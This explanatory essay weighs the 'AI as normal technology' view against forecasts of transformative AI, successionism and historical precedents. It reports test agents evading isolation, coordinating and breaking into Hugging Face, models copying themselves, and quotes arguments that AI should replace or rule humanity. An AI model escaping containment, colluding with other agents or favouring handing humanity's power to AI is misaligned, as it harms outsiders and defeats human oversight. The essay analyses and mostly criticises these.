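*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, appeared in April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It describes a future in which AI systems take over AI research, improve very quickly and soon surpass people at almost everything. In November, members of both groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

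The statement defines "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology, broadly speaking, until strong AGI exists, and that if developers built and deployed it within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all". Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. When they wrote, the median forecasts of the three *AI 2027* signatories were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

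Both sides expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. In the *Asterisk* statement, both expect that AI could match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029.

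Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo's group about the path to strong AGI. Kokotajlo's group expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do all of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory alone, because a system would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would slow development. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

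Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern in a much larger set of arguments. They used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but seldom about present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed on the current state of the technology but not on how fast it would advance or whether people could recover from failures. One podcast's guests are not a fair sample, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor do disagree with their opponents about a present fact, how quickly people are adopting AI.

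### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

Some critics think the idea of superintelligence has spread because it is useful to powerful people. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes this case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema (2025). He observes that some of the loudest warnings come from people building the systems, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He argues that the warnings make these people look indispensable, help to justify enormous valuations and draw attention away from workers whose movements are already monitored by an algorithm. He also notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. Because the date keeps moving, it stays close enough to attract investment but too distant for anyone to be held to it.

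In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on general AI offer sweeping visions of transformed societies and treat the technology like the philosopher's stone.

O'Sullivan gives good reasons to distrust a company's forecasts about its own product, but he doesn't show that the forecasts are false, since someone can profit from a true warning. His explanation also fits poorly with people who want to stop the companies, including those behind the call to prohibit superintelligence. The same suspicion can apply to claims that AI is normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is still popular mainly because people want it to be true. A company trying to avoid regulation could also find the word "normal" useful.

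### Adoption and capability in 2026

The economic figures so far look ordinary. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, wrote in May that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. Employment and pay were still rising for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace.

Adoption has grown steadily. On one question in a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If that pace of half a percentage point a month held, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. This would be much faster than electrification, but it overstates how fast AI is spreading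 by comparison, because a firm can answer yes after using a chatbot for a few emails, whereas David measured how much of a factory's power came from electric motors.

Capabilities rose much faster over roughly the same period. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on its standard set-up.

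Narayanan and Kapoor expected this gap, but so did their opponents, since the joint statement allows for rapid gains on tests and gradual adoption until strong AGI arrives. Slow adoption in 2026 is therefore good evidence against the prediction that chatbots would transform the economy within a year or two, but weak evidence about what general AI would do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that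 about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

Much of this resembles an industrial accident. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, the barriers around a hazardous process failed, and outsiders were harmed. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* calls it "an accidental cyberattack" and recounts that Hugging Face turned to an openly available model, GLM 5.2, after closed models failed to defend it. Investigations followed, and lawmakers took an interest, as Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* describes. Thompson considers an early period of "safety chaos" normal for a new technology, citing meatpacking and coal mining, and the break-in could fit that pattern.

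The agents differed from gas escaping from a mine because they worked out for themselves whom to attack and how, and hundreds of them shared information about how to get out. An engineer can calculate where gas will go, but a barrier around capable agents has to withstand their search for its weak points.

The timing also fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, because this harm happened during a test. The test took place at a leading AI company, which had strong reason to get containment right. Anthropic disclosed other cases the same month, in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

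A defender could fairly reply that misconfigured tests are the kind of failure ordinary engineering can fix, and that people did stop the agents. The incidents provide little evidence about whether AI will transform the economy slowly, but they make it harder to believe that control is easy, at least for companies in a hurry.

### What would count against the position

Narayanan and Kapoor say that no single product launch should change anyone's mind. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one tests their view. They also describe their core thesis as almost a tautology to those who share it, and as a prescription as much as a prediction. Evidence cannot refute a prescription, so their predictions need to be tracked separately.

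The joint statement contains the clearest test of the normal-technology view, which will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI by about 2035. The test may be hard to apply, because Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people would know general AI had been built, even after the fact. They titled one of their 2025 sequels *AGI is not a milestone*, and they deny that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

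According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his view significantly if a general personal assistant that worked well straight away appeared in 2025 or 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system for capabilities that could have large real-world effects.

They doubt that recursive self-improvement, the process that Good expected to cause an "explosion", would lead to superintelligence, because a better design does not remove outside obstacles such as regulation or scarce real-world data. But they make their largest concession here, acknowledging that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude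 "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, and leading a quarter of the work under supervision is well short of doing all of it.

Faster AI research alone would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but it would count heavily against them if the obstacles outside the laboratory also began to weaken. For example, new firms run mostly by AI might take over regulated industries in two or three years, without the decades of reorganisation that factories needed.

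## The case that advanced AI is the next stage of life

Some writers defend describing AI as something like a separate species, a description Narayanan and Kapoor reject. These writers think advanced AI should be compared to the first cells, the first animals and the first speakers of a language, rather than to electricity and steam.

### Butler, Moravec and Lovelock

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who farmed sheep in the province and had been defending Darwin in the same paper. In *darwin among the machines*, Rekveld reports knowing of no earlier text that describes people building their own evolutionary successors.

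In the letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler describes machines as a new kingdom beside plants and animals. He argues that they descend from simple ancestors, ultimately the lever, and have changed much faster than any animal. Usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, and some machines carry useless parts left over from older models, as animals carry rudimentary organs. People keep making machines better at regulating themselves, and Butler expects this power to become for machines what intellect is for humans. He predicts that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race."

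Butler did not expect the machines to kill anyone. He thought they would look after humanity as people look after horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues similarly that a superintelligence would not wipe out humanity because people would be so useful to it. But this would protect people only while they remained useful. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work.

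Butler predicted a comfortable captivity for humans, then ended by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine. If people found that impossible, he added, they were already slaves. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. Two years later, in "Lucubratio Ebria", he described tools as extra limbs, which makes a person with a machine a more capable animal rather than the servant of a rival. Later writers disagree about whether machines are successors to humanity or extensions of it.

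The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed machines as humanity's successors in *Mind Children* (1988). For most of the history of life, genes carried nearly everything that parents passed on. Humans added culture, which changes faster but still needs human bodies to carry it. Moravec argued that machines able to design and build their own replacements could carry on culture without those bodies. He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that life began as self-copying clay crystals. In this theory, carbon molecules were at first only useful to the clay, but later took over the copying. Moravec expected machines to develop similarly, from aids to human life into a form of life that could do without it. He regarded them as humanity's children and hoped that people could join them by moving their minds into computers.

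James Lovelock is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and the Earth together keep the planet fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted electronic beings that would design themselves and think perhaps 10,000 times faster than people. We would seem to them about as slow as plants seem to us. He still expected them to preserve organic life, because it helps to keep the planet cool and they would need a cool planet too. Like Butler's, this reassurance depends on a shared need. That need would give the machines a reason to protect forests and plankton, but a much weaker reason to protect eight billion people, and no reason if they found another way to keep cool.

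### Tegmark's three stages

Tegmark, whose twelve scenarios appear above, named his 2017 book *Life 3.0* after the last of three stages of life. He sorts living things into these stages by how much of themselves they can redesign within a lifetime. He calls the body "hardware" and behaviour, including the knowledge and skills behind it, "software".

A bacterium belongs to Life 1.0. It may swim towards sugar without having learned to, because its DNA fixes both its body and its rule for swimming. Only evolution can change either one, over many generations. Humans belong to Life 2.0. They cannot choose to grow a larger brain, but they can learn Portuguese or surgery. Tegmark estimates that a person's synapses, the connections between brain cells, store about 100 terabytes, whereas human DNA stores about one gigabyte. Most of what an adult knows therefore could not have come from the genes.

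Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well as its software, which nothing alive today can fully do. It could build itself more memory or a second body if needed. Tegmark acknowledges that the boundaries between stages are blurred, since mice learn a little and people already fit themselves with pacemakers. He estimates that Life 1.0 appeared about four billion years ago and Life 2.0 about 100,000 years ago, and that Life 3.0 might arrive within a century.

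The three-stage scheme explains why such a change could be fast. Learning lets behaviour change within a lifetime rather than over generations, and design would let bodies do the same. But the scheme is a classification, so it cannot show that Life 3.0 will ever exist. Life 3.0 also would not have to be a machine, because people who could redesign their own bodies thoroughly enough would qualify.

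### Technology as part of life's lineage

The astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker reaches a similar conclusion without considering what machines can do. In *AI Is Life*, she argues that definitions of life keep failing because they classify individual things and neglect the lineages that produce them. She defines life as everything that can exist only through evolution and selection, and calls something "alive" if it is actively carrying out that process. A dead cat and a pencil are therefore life but not alive.

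Walker's example of a lineage is the satellite. Nobody could launch one without Newton's laws of gravitation, and Newton needed geometry and clocks. Those required animals capable of abstract thought, whose ancestry goes back about 3.8 billion years. Likewise, ravens could not have existed without feathered dinosaurs, or ChatGPT without human language. Walker accepts that companies choose their designs, while ravens did not choose wings. She considers this a difference of degree, because human choice is a more directed kind of selection, made possible by evolved brains.

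AI almost trivially counts as life under this definition, but so does a doorknob, so meeting the definition gives no reason to expect AI to change the world greatly. Walker also makes a bolder claim, that "thinking" technologies may be the next major evolutionary transition. The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith used that term for changes such as the rise of many-celled organisms and of language, and linked them to new ways of storing and passing on information. Walker thinks such a change is happening again, on the scale of the whole planet. She cites language models, which draw on enormous amounts of text from around the world, and systems that monitor the planet's health.

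Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, also emphasises continuity in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that life has always been a kind of computation, because a cell reads coded instructions and uses them to build a copy of itself. He says many of evolution's largest steps were mergers. In one, an ancient cell took in another, whose descendants became the mitochondria that now supply our cells with energy. He sees AI as part of another merger, between people and machines that depend on each other, so he rejects the idea that they are two species competing for one planet.

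### The argument they share

These writers disagree about a good deal, but most of them rely on something like the following argument.

1. Whether something belongs to the history of life depends on how it arose or on what it does, not on whether it consists of cells.
2. That history includes a few great steps, at which living things gained a new way to store information, pass it on or redesign themselves.
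3. Advanced AI comes out of that history and will bring another gain of this size.
4. Advanced AI is therefore the next stage of life.

The "or" in the first premise can mislead because it joins two different tests. Walker's test is how a thing arose, and Tegmark's is what it can do, so a pencil passes hers and fails his. Even if AI counts as life because of its ancestry, it doesn't follow that it must have aims and offspring, as animals do. That depends on what AI systems actually do, which is covered in a later section.

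The third premise is a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute it. Printing and the internet also gave people new ways to store and pass on information, so anyone defending the argument has to explain why AI marks a new stage when they did not. The most likely answer is that an AI system might design its own successor, which neither printing nor the internet could do. That answer depends on how far AI research can run without people, which nobody yet knows.

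### What the word "technology" leaves out

People who call AI the next stage of life think advanced systems will differ from tools such as hammers. A system might pursue its own goals, secure the electricity and repairs it needs, and make modified copies of itself. The New Atlantis' *Will AI Be Alive?* calls general AI an artificial form of life "in a partial but real sense". It mentions openly available models from Meta and Alibaba that have made working copies of themselves, though those models still ran on computers that people had built and paid for.

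Of the traits AI might share with living things, having descendants would make the largest difference to prediction. Buyers' wants and a product's price help to forecast what an ordinary product will do, but forecasting what a population will do requires attention to which members leave the most copies. Suppose 1,000 AI agents do exactly what their owners intend and never copy themselves, while one faulty agent copies itself so that its line grows by 10% a week. After 73 weeks, the faulty line outnumbers the other agents. The line never grows if operators delete the copies as fast as they appear, so the calculation is a reason to watch for copying, not a forecast that it will become uncontrolled.

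On the measures used above, being the next stage of life would mainly make AI harder to reverse. A carmaker can recall a faulty model because cars don't reproduce. Australia imported about a hundred cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles, and it now has millions that nobody knows how to remove. The range of end states would also widen if each generation's aims could drift slightly from the last generation's. The biological comparison is little help in estimating speed, because earlier transitions took far longer than anyone expects this one to take.

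This view would lead to policies more like quarantine than product safety. Product-safety rules can rely partly on recalls and compensation after harm occurs, whereas rules on invasive species concentrate on preventing the first release because it may be irreversible. People would also have to ask what they owed the systems themselves. The New Atlantis recommends that humans act as AI's stewards, neither its masters nor its slaves. Calling AI "life" wouldn't settle that question, since conservationists may poison every rat on an island to protect seabirds, even though rats are alive.

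### Continuing, taking over and deserving to

Writers who call AI the next stage of life may mean only that it continues the history of life. Many also believe that AI will take over from humanity, and some believe that it should, but each of these claims needs its own argument.

New forms of life often live beside older ones, or inside them. Bacteria are still everywhere, billions of years after more complex cells appeared, and mitochondria joined their hosts without replacing them. AI could likewise be the next stage of life without ruling anyone. Predicting a takeover requires a further premise about competition or power.

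Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession, either to AI or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. None of these premises depends on AI being alive, so the argument would be just as strong if AI were plainly a machine. The doubtful premise is the last one, because Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence brings power.

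Even if an AI takeover were certain, that would not make it good. A doctor can be sure that an epidemic will spread and still try to stop it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and sees no alternative to humans permanently losing power once superintelligence exists. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told Teslo, though he preferred it to everyone's death. Butler also thought the machines would win, and he wanted to smash them. Someone might argue that a takeover should happen because whatever evolution produces is good, but few people would accept that premise, since it implies that malaria is good.

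Tegmark accepts that AI could become a new stage of life, yet the institute he leads has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Someone could also believe that AI deserves to inherit the world but expect governments to prevent it.

### The succession movement

Sutton also defends the moral claim. David A. Price interviewed him for a *Wall Street Journal* essay on people who are calm about the end of humanity. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that Price calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who did something wrong. When Price asked about AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

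The comparison with children is weaker than Sutton suggests. Parents accept the loss of control because they have good reason to think their children will be broadly like other people, and because courts and police restrain adults who do great harm. A couple who expected their child to kill everyone in the town would probably want the button. People also don't have to think DNA is sacred to object to dying, since most would object just as much if their bodies used some other molecule.

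Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has taken a similar position. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* quotes him as calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The wording is Tegmark's, from his summary of an argument he heard between Page and Elon Musk. Pairing the two adjectives makes it easy to miss that "desirable" is a moral claim and needs its own defence, separate from the claim about continuity implied by "natural".

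These ideas now have an organised following. Sigal Samuel describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), beginning with an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that they would want it to replace them. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further and have better experiences than people can imagine, people should let it, and Samuel reports that the audience applauded loudly.

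Another strand is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. He calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and wants people to help by developing AI as fast as possible. Vox says the successionist view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy attended the symposium. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, has invested in Verdon's company.

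This is good evidence that influential people find the ideas interesting, but weaker evidence that they agree with them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, attended the same symposium and said there that he wanted AI to remain a tool. People can invest in a company that makes efficient computers without endorsing human extinction. Sam Altman's post to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", reads more like a boast about speed than a view on whether AI should succeed humans.

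The movement's members also disagree about what a successor would be. On Faggella's *The Trajectory*, a show about what should come after humanity, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a wiser civilisation that uses AI and that people could belong to. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of Silicon Valley's ideologies, thinks the label "AI successionism" is too narrow. Torres's *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) argues that many people who reject it still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as the posthumans are versions of themselves, transformed by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres counts this as support for extinction too. That seems fair if the change is compulsory or leaves no room for ordinary people, but much less fair if it is one option among several.

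Samuel calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, accused Page and Sutton of "playing dice with humanity's future" in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) and said he thought this should be a crime.

In November 2026, a related argument began over "handoverism", the idea of letting AI systems take charge. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* relays an Axios report that some Anthropic employees close to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, think humans will and should hand over authority safely. Anthropic disputed this, and Amodei called it absurd. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that rule by AI, like autocracy, would lack legitimacy even if it were more efficient. He also distinguished governing from ordinary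 automation, such as an AI driving a car.

A handover of government differs from succession because people could go on living under AI rule, as they do in Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario. But a handover could give AI much of the control it would have after a takeover, without anyone wanting humanity to end. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know a handover is unwelcome and have no better plan. He considers every alternative worse than a handover, except not building superintelligence at all.

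### Who answers for the next stage?

Calling AI a stage of evolution can draw attention away from the people who build it. Unlike natural evolution, an AI company has directors, can be sued, and can decide not to train a model. In Commonweal in 2023, the philosopher Nolen Gertz argued more broadly that transhumanism, the movement to transcend human limits through technology, erodes social responsibility.

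In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that people find it painful to work on AI while recognising its risks, so ideas that relieve the pain tend to spread. The belief that replacement is heroic or inevitable does this very well, which may explain its appeal to the people building AI. His explanation is plausible, but it applies to comforting beliefs in general, whether true or false.

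A defender can reply that something can be alive and still have a maker who is responsible for it. Someone who breeds dogs to be vicious is to blame for the bites, even though the dogs are alive and have aims of their own. Walker's account also leaves room for the builders' responsibility, because she considers human selection the most directed part of the process. The reply is right that being alive would not stop AI from being somebody's fault, but it doesn't support anyone who blames evolution for their own actions.

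### Does evolution have a direction?

Biologists usually draw the history of life as a bush, with all living species as equally recent twigs, rather than as the series of upward steps that "next stage" suggests. Some lineages grow more complex, while others, including many parasites, have become simpler. Rekveld also doubts that humans rule the planet, and if they don't, AI could not inherit that position from them.

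Claiming to know where humanity is going also has an ugly precedent. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) recalls that Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, and his peers expected their science to guide people's most intimate choices and to help humanity "go more quickly where it is already headed". Verdon's faith in a cosmic drive has a similar structure, in which the destination is already fixed and good, and anyone who objects is merely causing a delay.

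Walker can answer part of this objection. She agrees that complexity does not increase along every lineage, and that multicellular life was not inevitable, although it evolved at least 25 times. In her view, the steps come in order because later ones depend on earlier ones. Eyes had to come before microscopes, and language before chatbots. AI can therefore be "next" in the sense that it builds on what came before, but this doesn't support the idea that AI had to come, or that it would be better than what it replaced.

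### What succession could lose

If Faggella's flame is consciousness, the plan fails completely unless the successor is conscious. The machines might build cities and prove theorems with no conscious being to enjoy them. No accepted test can currently show whether an AI system has experiences, so people could end consciousness while believing they were passing it on.

A conscious successor might still fail to preserve much of what people care about. Sutton told Jacobin that the "light of humanity", including its understanding and consciousness, could go on without "meat humans". But people value more than intelligence in general. They also value particular things, such as their children, their languages and the places where they grew up. A successor could preserve much of what humanity knew even if the people themselves had died.

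Some critics accuse successionists of wanting to maximise a single quantity, such as intelligence or entropy, with absurd results. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* agrees that nobody should do this, but points out that succession doesn't require it. For example, replacing every person with a copy of the AI model Claude 3 Opus would not maximise anything. The commenter calls that plan crazy, because the system could not sustain itself, but can imagine people growing attached to a later model that is compassionate, intelligent and poetic. Support for succession could therefore spread through affection for machines that people talk to every day, even among those with no interest in cosmic evolution.

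Successionists can reply that every generation loses something the previous one loved, and that few people today would want their great-great-grandparents to have kept the world as it was. That is true, but those generations had descendants who could remember what was lost, argue about it and bring it back, whereas human extinction would leave no one who might regret the choice.

Even a committed successionist has a strong reason to wait. If a worthy successor would be better than humanity, building it a century later would lose a hundred years of an era that might last for millions, while building an unworthy one could lose the whole era. Faggella's demand that the successor be worthy is therefore hard to reconcile with Verdon's demand for speed. The case for haste would be stronger if humanity were likely to destroy itself in the meantime, but defenders of haste would then have to show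 that rushing makes a worthy successor more likely than waiting does.

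## What earlier technologies and disasters did, and what they could have done

To be the most destabilising event in human history, general AI would have to be more destabilising than several earlier technologies and disasters. Farming and the industrial revolution changed human life more than anything else people have done. Nuclear weapons could still kill most of humanity. The Black Death and the population collapse in the Americas after 1492 each killed a larger share of humanity than either world war.

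### Farming

*From Foraging to Farming* (Weisdorf, 2003) dates the first shift to farming to about 10,000 years ago and says it led to civilisation and perhaps, later, to industry. According to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, settled life, farming, inequality, warfare, cities and states took lasting hold between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago. Ten thousand years is about 3% of the time our species has existed, but it is about 500 generations. Farming therefore scores very high on size and very low on speed, since hardly anyone living through the change could have noticed it.

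The change to farming was very hard to reverse. Farming a valley could feed many more people than foraging in it, so once a village had grown for a few generations, most of its people would have starved if they had returned to foraging. This was true even if farming had made them worse off, and many early farmers were shorter and had more disease than the foragers before them. A forum post, *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, says the bad period lasted around ten thousand years, but the evidence is too thin to support such a precise figure.

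Farming began before writing, so there is no record of what people expected from it. But people began farming independently in several parts of the world, so we can roughly compare the outcomes. In Mesopotamia, China, Mexico and the Andes, farming led to cities, rulers and taxes. In the highlands of New Guinea, people farmed for thousands of years without forming a state. Farming seems to have made hierarchy likely but not certain, so its range of end states was probably moderate.

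### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson tried to measure how much farming and industry sped up the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted three periods of steady growth to estimates of world output going back two million years. Each period, or "mode", has its own doubling time. The last column below shows how much the economy would grow during a 60-year life.

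| Mode | Doubling time | Growth in 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 224,000 years | 0.02% |
| Farming | About 909 years | 5% |
| Industry | About 15 years in practice, 6.3 in the model | Sixteenfold, at 15 years |

Industry has two doubling times because Hanson thinks the world was still moving from farming to industry when he wrote. His model combines the output of an old mode, $x$, with that of a new one, $y$, as $(x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$. If $a$ is large, total output is close to that of the larger mode, so the economy switches abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old. If $a$ is near zero, the two blend for a long time. Hanson estimates $a$ at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and at only 0.094 for industry. He suggests the low figure for industry arose because better farming freed workers for factories while better machines helped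 farmers.

Farming's doubling time was about 246 times shorter than foraging's, and industry's, at 6.3 years, was about 144 times shorter than farming's. Hanson asked what would happen if another jump of this size came. Dividing 6.3 years by 246 gives a doubling time of about 1.3 weeks, and by 144, about 2.3 weeks. In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

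The evidence for this forecast is weak. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year, and would run short of land, metal and energy long before reaching that size. Hanson also fitted a second model, which adds four exponentials together, and its average error was almost as small (1.8%, compared with 1.7%). By the same reasoning, that model gives a next doubling time of anything from 18 days to four years. His preferred model gave 1976 and 1996 as sample dates for the next jump, and both had passed without one. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foraging and early farming "pretty poor".

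Others see a smooth acceleration rather than Hanson's jumps. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, found that the economy has on average grown faster the larger it has become. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which would have been unthinkable in the Middle Ages. A simple model of this sets the growth rate at $g = s y^B$, where $y$ is world output and $s$ and $B$ are constants. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* estimated $B$ at about 0.55 for the past 12,000 years. At that value, each doubling would take about two-thirds as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time and output would become infinite on a particular date.

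That cannot happen. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had the same problem in 1960, when they fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it became infinite in 2026. The commenter accepts that growth may have come in bursts, since output in 1820 was surprisingly high by his own model, but he adds that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no better than verbal argument. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how much weight such trends deserve in forecasting. The trends do show that growth has sped up more than a hundredfold since people began to farm, so a forecast of much faster growth isn't absurd merely because it would break with the present, though they can't show that AI would cause it.

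### The industrial revolution

The charts in Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* are the best attempt to compare the industrial revolution with everything else in recorded history. Muehlhauser dates the revolution in Britain to roughly 1760–1830 and finds that most world trends turned upwards between 1800 and 1880. His six measures are life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, the capacity to wage war and the share of people living in a democracy.

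In *Three wild speculations*, Muehlhauser sums up recorded history: "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." Before the industrial revolution, average life expectancy around the world may have varied by about five years over many centuries. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its highest pre-industrial level. Income per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800, then reached $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Fewer than 1% of people lived in a democracy in 1800.

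This is strong evidence about the size of the changes, but it has some gaps. He found no long-run data on happiness or on people's relationships. His figures for energy and war cover only the most developed parts of East and West, and he counts war-making capacity as a sign of well-being because a society that can fly bombs around the world can also fly medicine. He assumes for convenience that industry caused all these changes, and says this assumption is "quite plausibly wrong".

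The flat line for income per person before 1800 can also mislead. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong quotes the writer Matthew Yglesias's point that technology kept improving before industrialisation, but the extra food fed more people, so income per person hardly rose. Income alone therefore doesn't show most of what farming did.

Workers also gained late. A composite measure of English welfare described by LSE (2022) shows no improvement by 1800, and by 1850 it had improved about a fifth less than income alone suggests. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, nevertheless denies that the period is a model for a technology that badly damages workers' living standards. He thinks the industrial revolution mattered most for the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technical progress over the long run. General AI that could do research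 would be another such method, so on this account the industrial revolution is a closer precedent than any single machine.

Nobody could now undo the industrial revolution without mass death. The world had about one billion people in 1800 and has more than eight billion today, most of whom depend on factory-made fertiliser, fuel and transport.

Informed people at the time disagreed about where industrialisation would lead. Thomas Malthus, writing in 1798, expected population to grow until most people were poor again. Robert Owen, who ran a cotton mill, hoped that machines would support prosperous cooperative villages. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would run out of cheap coal and lose its industrial lead as a result. Marx expected the workers to overthrow the factory owners. Econlib's *Why should it be different this time?* (2017) says that he saw the harm of the transition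 clearly but missed the long rise in living standards.

Two centuries of growth followed, which hardly any of them had predicted. So did democracies, communist states, two world wars and a warming climate. The outcomes they expected were of very different kinds, but few were extreme by the standards of AI forecasts. Butler did predict that machines would come to rule people, though he may have been joking.

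Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argues in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018) that a huge change may offer little chance to influence it, because influence requires an outcome that could go either way and then stay that way. He imagines an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well for people today, and it isn't clear that this man could have done much.

His point is about what one person could influence, which is slightly different from the third measure. A gambler at a roulette table faces a wide range of outcomes and can't influence any of them. The Englishman of 1780 might likewise have had good reason to be unsure whether his great-grandchildren would live under a king, a parliament or a workers' committee, but no way to affect it.

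### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons arrived much faster. Scientists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. The American arsenal peaked at around 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet arsenal reached about 40,000 in 1986. The world now has about 12,000 warheads.

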